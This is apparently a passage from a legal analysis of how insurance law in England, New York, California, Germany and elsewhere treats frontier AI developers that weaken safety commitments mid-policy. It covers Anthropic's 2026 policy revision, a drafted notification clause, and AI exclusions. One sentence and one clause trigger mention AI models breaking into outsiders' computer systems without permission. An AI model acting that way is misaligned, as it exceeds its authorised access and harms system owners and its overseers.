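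Under American law, an applicant must also correct answers that become untrue before the contract is complete. In Stipcich v Metropolitan Life (1928), a man's ulcer returned after he had applied for life insurance, and the US Supreme Court held that he had to tell the insurer. This differs from a duty to volunteer information, because the applicant has already given an answer that is no longer true. Many American application forms for cyber and D&O cover also require the applicant to report changes up to the day cover begins, and let the insurer withdraw its quotation in response.

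If a developer asks to amend its policy during the policy year, the English duty of disclosure applies again, but only to changes in the risk that are relevant to the amendment. If the fictional developer asks in month six to raise its limit from $50 million to $75 million, it should disclose that it dropped the promise a month earlier, because the insurer would cover more of any large loss. If it only wants to add a newly leased office, dropping the promise is probably irrelevant. A developer that requests no amendment may have nothing to report until renewal.

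### How English courts read clauses about increased risk

English courts have long held insurers to the risk they accepted. Jing (2014), in *Warranties and doctrine of alteration of risk during the insurance period*, describes Shaw v Robberds, an 1837 case about a kiln insured for drying corn. The owner once let a friend dry bark in it, which was more dangerous, and the kiln caught fire. The insurer had to pay because a single use for bark did not change the kiln's normal use.

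Insurance Law Monthly's *Policy terms affecting increase of risk* states an exception under which the insurer owes nothing if the policyholder alters the nature of the risk. Smith, in *The effect of subsequent increases of risk on contracts of insurance*, argues that this is not a real exception and that the outcome depends on what the policy covers. The difference is probably small for a developer. One that insured a chatbot business and then began operating driverless taxis would struggle to recover for a crash on either view.

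Insurers have tried to get more protection by adding clauses about increased risk. In *Kausar v Eagle Star* (1996), the Court of Appeal considered a shop policy that required the policyholder to report any change that increased the risk of injury or damage. Cover would stop until the insurer agreed in writing to accept the increased risk. Lord Justice Staughton pointed out that, read literally, the clause would end cover whenever a hurricane was forecast or a fire spread down the street. The court held that the clause applied only if circumstances had changed so much that the insurer had never agreed to cover the new situation. Lord Justice Saville reasoned that an insurer takes a premium for accepting the chance of a loss, so it cannot withdraw because that chance turns out to be higher than it thought.

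The High Court followed this approach in *Scottish Coal Company Ltd & Ors v Royal and Sun Alliance Insurance* (Steel, 2008), a case that resembles a dispute over AI safety practices. The insurers understood that the company would soon close one area of its underground mine. In January 2000, facing a gap in production, the company decided to keep mining there and to cut through a pillar of coal that an old roadway crossed. It did not follow its consultants' advice on supporting the roadway, or its own design, and in May the roof collapsed.

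The policy would end if there was a "material change in the original risk". The judge, Steel, held that the plan "may well have increased the risk but it did not change it", since the policy covered roof falls. The insurers also relied on a clause requiring the company to take reasonable steps to prevent loss. This argument failed too, because they had to show that managers recognised the danger and did not care whether they averted it. A developer that ignores its own safety team's advice could make the same arguments as the company, unless its executives knew that the remaining precautions were inadequate.

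The insurer did better in *Ansari v New India Assurance Ltd*, a 2009 Court of Appeal decision reported by Estates Gazette. The owner of a commercial building had told his insurer that it had automatic sprinklers. The policy would end if any of the facts stated in the proposal materially changed, unless the insurer agreed in writing to continue it. When a fire broke out in September 2005, the sprinklers failed because someone had shut off their water supply.

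The court held that the clause covered only changes that took the risk outside what both sides had reasonably contemplated. Under the usual meaning of "material", which the court declined to apply, the policy would have lapsed whenever something happened that a prudent insurer would take into account. Shutting off the sprinklers indefinitely met the court's narrower test, so the insurer did not have to pay. A short shutdown for repairs probably would not have met it.

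The wording helps to explain why the insurer won. According to the legal site InsureReinsure, the trial judge distinguished Kausar because its clause was about changes that increased the risk, whereas this one was about changes to the facts in the proposal. The judge also found that the owner knew the sprinklers were not working, although the owner had not shut them off himself, so he could not rely on another clause that protected him from other people's acts if he did not know about them.

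If the fictional policy contained the Ansari clause, a developer that permanently stopped testing its models in month five would be in much the same position as the building's owner. It is less clear whether the clause would cover dropping the promise to delay. A promise about the future is not obviously a "fact", and both sides would expect the developer to revise its safety framework during the year. The insurer would have to argue that nobody expected the developer to remove that particular promise.

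Both cases predate the 2015 Act, which may now soften the result. If a court treats the clause as a warranty, section 10 restores cover once the policyholder puts the breach right. A developer that stopped testing in month five and resumed in month seven could be insured again in month eight. But section 10 excludes losses attributable to something that happened during the breach, so the developer would have no cover for losses from a model it released untested in month six.

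### New York's increase-of-hazard clause

The best-known American clause is in New York's standard fire policy, which state law sets out and many other states have copied. The insurer is not liable for a loss that happens while the hazard is "increased by any means within the control or knowledge of the insured", unless it has agreed otherwise in writing. The clause does not require the policyholder to report anything, but one that wants to stay covered must ask for the insurer's agreement.

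The change must make the insured loss materially more likely or more severe. Page's old American treatise (*Sec 2603 Conditions Against Increase Of Risk*) gives the example of a factory whose owner puts it to a more dangerous use. Courts interpret conditions against increased risk strictly. Necessary repairs do not count, and neither does a temporary increase that ended before the loss, unless the policy expressly provides otherwise. The word "while" in the New York clause has a similar effect, because cover resumes when the hazard returns to its earlier level.

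The policyholder must also have controlled the change or known about it. In an example from Jing, a neighbour starts storing fireworks without the policyholder's knowledge. That makes a fire more likely, but the New York clause would not apply.

If the fictional liability policy contained this clause, deleting the promise from the framework in month five would probably not affect cover, because a change in wording alone does not make a model more dangerous. Cover would be at risk once the developer released a model that it would previously have held back. Its executives would have controlled the release and known about it. The clause does not expressly require the increased hazard to have caused the loss, so a dangerous release could also put cover for unrelated claims at risk while the model remained in use.

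Liability policies rarely contain an increase-of-hazard clause. The standard American general liability form lets the insurer inspect the business and audit the premium, but it has no such clause. D&O policies usually address specific corporate events, such as a merger or a large acquisition, rather than changes in safety practices. An insurer could add an increase-of-hazard clause to a frontier developer's policy, or make the safety promise a warranty. Jing notes that in New York a breach of warranty defeats cover only if it materially increases the risk of loss, so the insurer would again have to show that the change made the business more dangerous.

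### Countries with a duty by statute

Under section 23 of Germany's Insurance Contract Act, a policyholder may not increase the insured risk, or let anyone else increase it, without the insurer's consent. The rule applies once the applicant submits its offer, even before the policy begins. A policyholder that later realises it has increased the risk, or learns that the risk has increased for some other reason, must notify the insurer without undue delay.

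Sections 24 to 27 set out the consequences:

- If the policyholder increased the risk deliberately or through gross negligence, the insurer may end the contract immediately. In most other cases it must give one month's notice.
- The insurer may instead charge a premium that reflects the higher risk, or exclude that risk. If the premium rises by more than 10%, the policyholder may leave.
- The insurer loses these rights if it does not use them within one month of learning of the increase, or if the risk returns to its earlier level.
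- If a loss follows a deliberate breach, the insurer pays nothing. If the breach was grossly negligent, it may reduce the payment according to the degree of fault.
- Where the breach was a failure to report an increase, the insurer can refuse or reduce payment only if the loss happened more than a month after the notice should have arrived, and only if it did not already know.
- The insurer must still pay if the increase did not cause or enlarge the loss, or if it let its month for ending the contract pass before the loss happened.
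- None of these rules applies to an immaterial increase, or to one that the parties evidently meant the policy to cover.

In the fictional case, the German insurer would pay nothing if the executives knew that dropping the promise would increase the risk and the model that caused the $80 million loss had crossed a threshold, because the developer would have delayed that model's release under the old promise. If the model had not crossed a threshold, the old promise would not have stopped its release, so the insurer would have to pay the full $50 million. It would also have to pay if its underwriter read the new framework when the developer published it in month six, then did nothing for a month. A frontier developer might negotiate a milder duty, which German law allows for large commercial risks.

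In France, under article L113-2 of the Insurance Code, the policyholder must report new circumstances that increase the risk and make its original answers inaccurate or out of date, within 15 days of learning of them. The insurer may then propose a higher premium or end the contract on 10 days' notice. If the policyholder stays silent in good faith, the insurer generally reduces its payment in proportion to the premium it should have received.

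In China, article 52 of the Insurance Law requires the insured to notify the insurer, as the contract provides, when the risk materially increases. The insurer may then charge more or end the policy. If it received no notice, it need not pay for a loss that the increase caused. Chinese courts distinguish lasting changes from isolated ones. In a case Jing describes, a driver who had insured his car for private use charged four hitchhikers 25 yuan for a ride, and they hijacked the car. The court held that a single paid trip had not changed the car's use.

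Requiring the increase in risk to have caused the loss protects the policyholder from losing cover over something irrelevant to the loss. Jing objects that this can be unfair to the insurer, which carries a higher risk for the old premium and must still pay in full for any unrelated loss. Italy avoids this by reducing the payment in proportion to the premium. If the fictional insurer would have charged $5 million without the promise to delay, it would pay 80% of the limit, or $40 million.

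### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

Anthropic made a similar change to its safety framework in 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says of these recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

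Anthropic still commits to delaying a highly capable model as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also commits to delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs. It promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. It has added a duty to publish risk reports every three to six months, which must cover noteworthy changes from the practices it previously described.

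In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) explained that its capability thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. It also said that governments had acted slowly and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards required at later thresholds. In the policy itself, Anthropic adds that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

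Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported the change as the end of a pledge. The argument against the change is that a promise to pause matters most when a competitor's progress would put a paused developer at a disadvantage. Anthropic replies that it could have kept the old structure only by defining the later safeguards so loosely that they were easy to meet.

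People also disagree about what Anthropic had promised. In the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant acknowledged that an earlier statement about delaying development did not explicitly mention a unilateral pause, but thought it would be odd to read it as excusing Anthropic from delaying if its competitors did not. An insurer relying on such a promise would first have to show that it applied even if competitors did not delay.

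There is no public information on what Anthropic told its insurers or whether its policies contain a notification clause. Suppose a similar developer had bought insurance on January 1, 2026, attached its old framework to the application, and made the same revision on February 24. Without a notification clause, it would have no duty under English law to report the revision. The Kausar clause would probably not help the insurer, since the revision at most increased the risk.

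The Ansari clause would give the insurer a better argument. Anthropic had revised its safety policy three times before 2026, so an insurer of a similar developer should have expected further changes, but perhaps not the loss of the central commitment. New York's increase-of-hazard clause would require evidence that the developer's models or operations had become more dangerous. In France, the developer would have until March 11 to report the revision if it increased the risk. In Germany, the developer would need the insurer's consent before any material increase in risk. An insurer that read the new safety policy on the day it took effect would have until March 24 to respond.

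### Wording, practice and capability

Much of the uncertainty comes from confusing changes in wording with changes in practice. A developer can delete a promise to test but keep testing as carefully as before, or quietly stop testing without withdrawing the promise. It can also release a much more capable model without changing its safety practices. The table's entries apply if the developer's insurance policy contains the relevant clause or German law governs the policy.

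| What changes in month five | Kausar clause | Ansari clause | New York increase-of-hazard clause | German statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer deletes its promise to delay, but tests and releases models as before | No effect | Arguable | Probably no effect | Arguable |
| It stops testing new models for good | Probably no effect | Cover probably stops | Cover probably stops once it releases an untested model | It probably needs the insurer's consent |
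| It releases a much more capable model after its usual tests | No effect | Probably no effect | Arguable | Probably no effect if both sides expected such models |

More capable models may increase the risk more than any change of wording, but most of these rules would not help the insurer, because frontier developers normally release stronger models and an insurer that covers a developer for a year should expect this. An insurer that wants to reconsider the price when a model reaches a particular level of capability has to specify that level in the policy.

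### A clause with measurable triggers

Jing recommends that insurers list the changes a policyholder must report. The Principles of European Insurance Contract Law, a model code, go further and give no effect to a clause about increased risk unless the increase is material and of a kind the contract specifies. Marine insurance offers a model for what should happen after notice. Under a "held covered" clause, described in the English and Scottish Law Commissions' *Insurance Contract Law Issues Paper 2 Warranties* (2006), a shipowner that promptly reports a breach of certain warranties stays insured, if necessary on new terms and for an extra premium. If the two sides cannot agree on these, a court or arbitrator decides. An AI insurer could combine these ideas:

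> The policyholder must send the insurer each new version of its safety framework on the day it takes effect. It must also notify the insurer within 10 business days after a senior manager, or the head of the team that tests its models, learns that (1) it has released a model before finishing every test in Schedule A; (2) a model has exceeded the score that Schedule A sets for any test; (3) a safeguard in Schedule B has been out of operation for more than 72 hours in any 30 days; (4) it has released a model that the framework attached to this policy would have required it to delay; or (5) one of its models has entered an outsider's computer system without permission. Cover continues unchanged for 30 days after notice, during which the insurer may propose a higher premium or new terms. An arbitrator will decide any disagreement. If the policyholder does not give notice, the insurer may reduce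 its payment for a loss that the unreported event caused or increased to the sum it would otherwise owe, multiplied by the premium it charged and divided by the premium it would have charged after notice.

In the fictional case, the developer would send the insurer its new framework in month five. Deleting the promise would have no other effect, because trigger 4 refers to the framework attached to the policy. If the developer then released a model that the old framework would have delayed, it would have to report the release. If it didn't, the model caused the loss in month eight, and the insurer would have charged $5 million after notice, the insurer would pay $40 million. If the model had not crossed a threshold and no other trigger applied, the insurer would pay the full $50 million.

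The clause also works fairly well when a developer revises its safety policy often. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026. A developer that did the same would send five documents, and nobody would first have to decide which changes were material.

The capability triggers are harder to apply. If a developer does not know whether a model has crossed a threshold, it may not know whether its old framework required a delay. A test score is easier to check but goes out of date. If new models routinely pass a biology test, a limit that seemed demanding in January could require a notice for every release by summer, and the insurer would learn little from the notices. The parties could update Schedule A before each major release. In England, each update would amend the policy, so the developer would also have to disclose any relevant changes in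 the risk.

The clause would not require a developer to report problems it has not noticed, because the 10 days run from when it learns of an event. Anthropic, for example, learned of its models' break-ins only by reviewing old test records. A developer in that position would not have breached the clause, and might even have a reason not to look for problems. The insurer could require the developer to review its test records every three months and certify the results, but it would have to do so explicitly. In Scottish Coal, the insurers argued that a right to inspect the mine obliged the company to keep them informed throughout the policy. Steel called this a startling extension of the duty of good faith and said it would need "the clearest language".

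A scheduled mid-year review would be simpler. The Scottish Coal policy was due to end on April 1, 2000, unless the insurers were satisfied after a new inspection. Both sides accepted that the company had to disclose its change of plan at that point, and the judge found that it had not disclosed the plan to mine through the roadway. The insurers still lost their non-disclosure defence because they later extended the policy knowing what the company had left out. The judge saw other significant obstacles to that defence, since none of the insurers' own underwriters had testified that the plan would have affected their decision.

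## What can the insurer do mid-term, and what only at renewal?

During the policy year, an insurer in New York or California can usually cancel or reprice a standard business policy only for reasons listed in a statute. In England, its power to do so depends on the policy's wording. When the policy expires, the insurer can raise the price, add exclusions or refuse to renew for almost any reason, although New York and California require advance notice. Neither state applies these rules to surplus lines insurance, which is sold by insurers the state has not licensed. A frontier developer probably buys much of its cover from such insurers.

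Mid-term cancellation, unlike rescission, ends cover only for the future. The law restricts it because an insurer could otherwise collect premiums while the risk looked small and cancel once a loss looked likely. As a result, the insurer may have to cover a developer that has become much riskier at the old price for months.

### New York's permitted grounds

Public.Law's *N.Y. Insurance Law Section 3426* sets out the New York rules. During the first 60 days of a new policy, but not of a renewed one, the insurer may cancel for any lawful reason on 20 days' written notice. An insurer that had little time to examine a developer's application can use those 60 days to ask for test records, and cancel if it finds them unsatisfactory.

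After 60 days, the insurer must give 15 days' notice and rely on a listed ground. The most relevant to an AI developer are:

- failure to pay the premium;
- discovery of fraud or material misrepresentation in obtaining the policy or presenting a claim;
- discovery of an act, omission or breach of a policy condition that "substantially and materially increases the hazard insured against" and happened after the current policy period began;
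- a material change in the risk that makes loss substantially more likely than the parties contemplated when the insurer issued or last renewed the policy.

A developer that switches off a safeguard, or releases a model it would previously have held back, gives the insurer a good argument that it has increased the hazard. Merely deleting a promise from its safety framework probably does not. Breaking a policy condition justifies cancellation only if the breach makes a loss more likely. For example, reporting a framework change ten days late breaks the developer's promise to the insurer but does not make its models more dangerous. New Hampshire protects policyholders less, because the General Court's *Cancellation or Refusal to Renew Commercial Insurance* lets an insurer cancel for a violation of any policy term.

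The ground for a material change in the risk can apply even if the developer has done nothing wrong. An insurer might use it if users discovered that a released model had a dangerous capability nobody had anticipated. It would be harder to use after an ordinary new release, because both sides would have expected one.

Big I New York's *Commercial Lines Policy Mid-Term Cancellation*, guidance from an insurance agents' association, advises that an insurer cannot cancel over a condition that existed before the policy took effect and must wait to refuse renewal. For example, if an insurer learned in month five that a developer had never used outside testers, and the developer had never claimed to, the insurer could not cancel for that reason. It could cancel if the developer dismissed its outside testers in month four and this substantially increased the hazard.

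If the hazard or the risk has increased, the insurer may raise the premium instead of cancelling. The statute contains no formula for the increase and no express power to add an exclusion or cut the limit mid-term.

The insurer's cancellation notice must also comply with the statute. In 1993 Calvert Insurance inspected a property in Queens and asked its owner to remove flammable materials and rubbish. It later sent a cancellation notice that gave the reason as "underwriting judgment, noncompliance of recommendations". The property burned about six months after the supposed cancellation. According to FindLaw's *Joseph v. Calvert Insurance Company*, the court accepted that the notice described an omission that increased the hazard, which is a permitted ground. But the notice did not cite the relevant part of the statute, so the cancellation had no effect and the owner won. An AI insurer could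 likewise owe $50 million because its notice was defective, even if it was right about the danger.

An insurer might try to avoid these limits by selling six-month policies, which would come up for renewal twice as often. New York generally prohibits policies shorter than a year. It makes an exception for a specific project that will take less than a year, which might include a single training run. Another exception lets a customer ask for a shorter liability policy, but only on an occurrence basis and only if the insurer also offers a one-year policy. A six-month claims-made policy for a developer's whole business would not normally qualify for either exception.

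### California's permitted grounds

California also restricts cancellation once a new policy has been in effect for more than 60 days, and from the first day of a renewal. Section 676.2 of its Insurance Code, published by Counsel Stack, has several grounds that suit an AI insurer better than New York's:

- The insurer discovers wilful or grossly negligent conduct by the developer, or a violation of state laws or regulations "establishing safety standards", that materially increases an insured risk.
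- The developer fails to carry out reasonable loss control requirements that it agreed to as a condition of getting the policy or a particular rate, and the failure materially increases an insured risk.
- The developer changes its activities in a way that materially adds to, increases or changes the risk, unless the policy already includes the new risk.

Loss controls are measures that make a loss less likely or less severe, such as sprinklers in a warehouse. The insurer of a frontier developer could require pre-release testing as a loss control and specify which tests the developer must complete. If the developer skipped one, the parties could still dispute whether this increased the risk, but not whether the developer had agreed to run it. A general description of testing in the application would give the insurer a weaker argument, because the developer might reply that it was describing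 its practice, not agreeing to a requirement.

California's wording may also cover earlier conduct than New York's. New York expressly requires the hazardous act to have happened during the current policy period. In California, it appears that only the insurer's discovery of the misconduct must come after the policy starts. If so, an insurer that learned in September of a grossly negligent decision made in March could cancel a policy that began in April.

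Instead of cancelling, the insurer may raise the rate, reduce the limit or change the conditions of cover for any of these three reasons. It must give 30 days' written notice explaining the change. It could therefore exclude one badly tested model and continue to insure the developer's other products. This seems more useful than cancellation because it matches the change in cover to the change in risk and keeps the developer insured against unrelated claims.

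### Is a transparency law a safety standard?

The courts have not decided whether SB 53, California's AI transparency act, is a law "establishing safety standards". The insurer can argue that it is, because SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own published safety framework. If the framework forbids releasing a model above a threshold without certain safeguards, a developer that releases one anyway violates state law by breaking a safety rule.

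The developer can answer that the state has set no safety standard, because the developer writes the framework and may rewrite it, whereas a business cannot change a fire code or a workplace safety regulation. Much of SB 53 also concerns publication and honesty. A misleading statement about a test may violate the Act, but it does not itself make the model more dangerous, and the insurer must show a material increase in an insured risk.

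The insurer's argument looks strongest when a developer ignores a safeguard its framework requires, and weakest when the developer publishes a document late. The insurer would not need to wait for the attorney general to sue, because section 676.2 treats the discovery of a violation and a court judgment as separate grounds for cancellation. But if the developer challenged the cancellation, the insurer itself would have to prove the violation.

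In the fictional case, this ground probably fails. The developer drops its promise to delay, publishes the new framework with a justification on time, and only then releases the model, so it has complied with the framework in force on the day of release. A developer that left the promise in place and ignored it would be in a worse position, even if it released the same model on the same day. If California adopts the state-set testing standards recommended to its governor in November 2026, a developer could no longer avoid a violation by editing its own rules, and the insurer's argument would be much stronger.

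### Policies outside the statutes

An insurer that cancels or refuses to renew a surplus lines policy need only follow the policy's own terms, according to the Surplus Line Association of California. Surplus lines insurers, which New York calls excess line insurers, take risks that licensed insurers are unwilling to cover. Lloyd's underwriters, who back some of the specialist AI products, sell to most American businesses this way. Sellers (2026) reports in *AI should inform underwriting decisions, not make them* that the head of CFC's American business sees AI pushing more risk into the surplus lines market.

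Excess liability insurance, which provides the higher layers of cover, is different because a licensed insurer may sell it. Both statutes apply to it but give the insurer more grounds to cancel. The table combines New York's section 3426 with California's rules, which come from FindLaw's *California Code, Insurance Code* and, for excess policies, Counsel Stack's *California § 676.6*.

| Type of policy | New York | California |
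|---|---|---|
| General liability or E&O from a licensed insurer | Statute applies | Statute applies |
| Surplus lines | Exempt | Exempt |
| Excess liability | Applies, but the insurer may also cancel if the layer below ends on certain listed grounds and the developer does not replace it without a gap | Applies, but the insurer may also cancel if the layer below changes materially or ends without replacement, or if that layer's insurer suffers a fall in its financial rating |
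| D&O | Not named, but probably within "commercial risk insurance" | Not named, and arguable |
| Reinsurance, including a captive's | Exempt | Exempt |

It is unclear whether California's statute covers D&O insurance. The statute names E&O and professional liability insurance, then adds insurance for legal liability for loss of, damage to or injury to "persons or property". A shareholder who loses money on the developer's shares has arguably lost property, but the phrase more naturally describes physical damage, such as a warehouse fire. The question may seldom matter, since many D&O policies let the insurer cancel only if the company does not pay the premium.

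If a policy covers a business with locations in several states, New York's statute applies only if the business has its headquarters in New York or the policy adopts the statute. A San Francisco developer with a New York office would therefore not get the statute's protection unless its policy adopted the statute, even if New York law governed other questions under the policy.

### Cancellation clauses in England

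English law has no list of permitted grounds for cancelling business insurance mid-term. An insurer cannot end a policy early merely because it thinks the risk has grown, unless the policy gives it a right to cancel. Many policies do, often on 30 days' notice and with a refund for the unused period.

A broad cancellation clause can let the insurer end cover for almost any reason. In Sun Fire Office v Hart (1889), the policy let the insurer end cover because of certain changes to the property or for any other cause, and the Privy Council held that the insurer could do so simply because it wished to, without proving that it had a good reason. If a frontier developer's policy had a similar clause, the insurer could give notice on the day it read a weakened safety framework, without showing that any model had become more dangerous.

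That freedom to cancel is valuable to the insurer, but the developer might have to find new cover within a month of a public incident. A large developer's broker would therefore try to limit the cancellation clause to non-payment or specific events. The same negotiation matters for a surplus lines policy in the United States, where the parties are in much the same position as in England.

### What changes at expiry

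At renewal, the insurer can demand a new application, charge more, lower the limit, exclude a model, make outside testing a warranty or refuse to renew. Under English law, it does not have to justify a refusal. A developer seeking renewal must also make a new fair presentation, which would include any important promise it has dropped during the year.

In New York, an insurer that refuses to renew must give its reason, but any lawful reason is enough. It can refuse because it dislikes the developer's new safety framework, without showing that the hazard has increased. California's rules, as published by FindLaw, also require the insurer to give reasons but do not limit them to a list.

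| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| When the insurer must give notice | If it will not renew, or will renew only with changed limits, less cover, a new exclusion, a higher deductible or a premium increase above 10% | If it will not renew, or will renew only with lower limits, less cover, a higher deductible or a rate increase above 25% |
| Normal notice period | 60 to 120 days before expiry | 60 to 120 days before expiry |
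| Very large customers | 30 to 120 days for a "jumbo risk" | No shorter period |
| Late notice, sent before expiry | Old terms continue until 60 days after notice | Old terms continue until 60 days after notice |
| Late notice, sent after expiry | Old terms continue for another year | Old terms continue until 60 days after notice |

New York calls a business a jumbo risk if its annual revenue exceeds $100 million and its annual liability premium for the policy is at least $500,000. The fictional developer pays $4 million, and any major frontier developer would easily pass the revenue test. The developer would therefore be guaranteed only 30 days' notice, half the usual minimum, though it may need more time than most companies to find another insurer. Excess liability policies also have a 30-day minimum. If an excess policy sits above at least $10 million of cover from licensed insurers, New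 York requires notice of a refusal to renew but not of changed terms.

Suppose the fictional policy runs from April 15, 2026 to April 15, 2027, and New York's statute applies. The insurer must send its notice by March 16, 2027. If it sends one on April 1, the old terms continue until May 31 unless the developer finds other cover first. The statute also increases an annual limit in proportion to the extension, so the 46 extra days would add about $6.3 million to the $50 million limit.

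If the insurer waits until April 20, after the policy has expired, the developer can keep the old terms for another year. The insurer would have to provide up to another $50 million of cover at no more than the old rate, even though it knew the developer had dropped its promise. An insurer that is still negotiating can protect itself by sending a preliminary notice on time, saying that the terms will change and that details will follow. The old terms then continue until the policy expires or 60 days after the detailed notice, whichever is later.

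### Why losing a claims-made policy affects the past

Losing a claims-made policy can leave a developer uninsured for models it released years ago. Suppose an insured developer releases a model in June 2026, and the model injures someone in March 2027. The insurer refuses to renew the policy in April, and the injured person sues in May. A claims-made policy would not cover the lawsuit, but an occurrence policy would, because the injury happened while the policy was in force.

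A new insurer may not fill the gap, because it may refuse to cover conduct before its own policy began or exclude incidents the developer already knows about. A renewal with a new exclusion can have the same effect. If the old insurer renews but excludes all claims arising from generative AI, the developer loses cover for new claims even about models it released when the policy had no such exclusion.

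A developer can reduce the danger in two common ways. Many claims-made policies let the policyholder report a known problem before the policy expires, and the insurer then treats a later claim about that problem as made during the policy period. The developer may also be able to buy an extended reporting period, often called tail cover, for later claims about earlier conduct. Reporting helps only with problems the developer has noticed, and tail cover costs extra and eventually ends.

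A claims-made insurer that declines to renew therefore gets some of the practical benefit of rescission without having to prove a false statement. It still has to pay claims already made, but it can avoid many later ones.

### How cyber insurers used renewal

Cyber insurance offers the best evidence that renewal can change how companies behave. Ransomware losses rose sharply from about 2020, and insurers responded by demanding multi-factor authentication (MFA). Insurance Insider US's *RPS* reports a broker's finding that nearly all cyber insurers began requiring MFA within a single year. In October 2021, PropertyCasualty360's *For cyber insurance, it's MFA or the highway* told brokers that their clients would need MFA for remote access at their next renewal. Gallagher's *Cybersecurity Controls are Driving Insurance Renewal Terms and Pricing* (2022) reports that by February 2022, underwriters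 were offering limits of only $100,000 to $250,000 to companies without MFA, or refusing to cover them for ransomware.

Many companies said that insurers' demands had changed their security practices. *The state of cyber resilience*, a 2022 survey by Microsoft and the broker Marsh, questioned more than 650 decision makers. *Cyber cover worth paying for?* reports that 41% said these demands had influenced their decisions to strengthen security controls or adopt new ones. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry research body, cites a 2024 survey by the security company Sophos, in which 76% had increased their investment to apply for cyber insurance. In another survey, by Delinea, 96% had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them.

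Sophos and Delinea sell security products, so they have an interest in these results. The surveys also measure what companies bought or decided, and a company can buy MFA without using it everywhere. Guy Carpenter's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* found that MFA had a strong positive effect only when companies implemented it fully. The Marsh and Microsoft figure is probably the most useful of the three because it concerns insurers' influence and not just spending, but most respondents did not report such influence.

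Cyber insurers influenced applicants' security mainly by refusing cover, and much less through price. In a 2024 survey of American insurers, agents and brokers, 69% knew of applicants who could not get cyber cover because they lacked minimum security practices (Claims Journal, *Insurance Industry Contributing to Improved Cyber Hygiene in the U.S., Survey Shows*, 2024). The Geneva Association describes a study by Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen, who analysed one of the largest American brokers' records of policies sold between 2019 and 2022. Ning found that external security scores had little effect on premiums, although they can help to predict incidents. Insurers relied more on applicants' own questionnaires when deciding whom to cover, and limited their exposure mainly by capping the amount of cover.

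Refusal can also exclude careful customers. Mott, Turner and colleagues (2023), in *Between a rock and a hard(ening) place*, drew on interviews and a workshop with 96 professionals with experience of the UK market. They concluded that the tougher market had raised security standards, but that some organisations could no longer buy useful cover, a few of them because of their industry, however good their security was. If insurers decide that all frontier developers are too dangerous to insure, a developer will gain nothing at renewal by testing its models better than its competitors do.

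### When the market softened

Insurers have more power at renewal when cover is scarce. Cyber prices stabilised during 2022, partly because customers had improved their controls and insurers competed harder for them, according to *More Clients Are Buying Cyber Insurance*, a Marsh article republished by ProgramBusiness. The share of clients buying higher limits rose from 10% in the second quarter of that year to 16% in the fourth.

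By 2026 prices were falling. Marsh reported average reductions of 7% in the UK in the first quarter, and 19% for companies with revenue between £1 billion and £5 billion. Double Octopus' *No MFA, No Policy*, which quotes these figures, argues that insurers have cut prices without relaxing their security demands. This is weak evidence because Double Octopus sells authentication products. Still, it would make sense for insurers to keep a requirement that most customers already meet. S&P Global reported signs that prices were nearing the lowest some insurers would accept.

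Frontier AI developers have alternatives that a small manufacturer does not, although their insurance market looks tighter because few insurers will offer large limits. Developers can fund a captive insurer or go without cover, and a specialist insurer may accept weaker terms to win a famous customer.

MFA was also easy to demand because thousands of customers could install the same inexpensive product. Delaying a frontier model, by contrast, could cost its developer far more than insurance does. Suppose the insurer charges $5 million without a promise to delay and $4 million with one. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion earns $1 million in less than an hour, so the discount alone would not persuade it to hold back an important release. Losing $50 million of cover is a stronger threat, but that is still less than two days' revenue. An insurer is more likely to change smaller decisions,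 such as whether to pay for outside testing or keep better test records.

### AI exclusions in 2026 renewals

In 2026, American insurers had a new option at renewal. ISO, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the industry, introduced optional generative AI exclusions in January. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three of them:

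- CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 applies to policies covering a company's products and completed work, and removes cover for bodily injury and property damage.

According to Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, CG 40 47 defines generative AI broadly, to include any machine-learning system trained on data that can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. A business that uses a chatbot to draft letters might argue that a particular injury had little to do with AI. A frontier developer could seldom argue this, because the model is its main product. Renewing such a developer's policy with CG 40 47 is therefore close to refusing to renew it, although the policy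 would still cover injuries unrelated to AI, such as a visitor slipping in the lobby.

It is harder to tell how often insurers have used these exclusions. A lawyer told Jergler in July that more insurers were filing them with state regulators, but their use would become clear only as renewals came in. Phillips (2026), in *Viewpoint*, notes that by November more than 60 insurance groups had filed to adopt AI exclusions, though not all had begun using them. That month, Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reported that exclusions were spreading through general liability and E&O policies and that most policyholders had not checked their cover.

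*AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) quotes a similar warning from Erin Kenneally, whose new company aims to give underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk. She has a commercial interest in the problem, but a customer could easily overlook an exclusion in a long renewal document. New York's notice rule should help customers of licensed insurers, because it requires the insurer to describe a new exclusion in plain terms and give the reasons for it. Surplus lines customers may have to find the exclusion themselves.

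Brokers have resisted the broadest wording. In October, Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, warned that a general AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", and said there had been very few claims so far (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Nick Studer argued that AI would often be impossible to separate from the other causes of a loss. Insurers can reasonably answer that a short claims history is a poor guide to a risk that can produce thousands of similar losses at once. Lyons gives the example of a faulty AI inspection system that approves an entire production run of defective goods.

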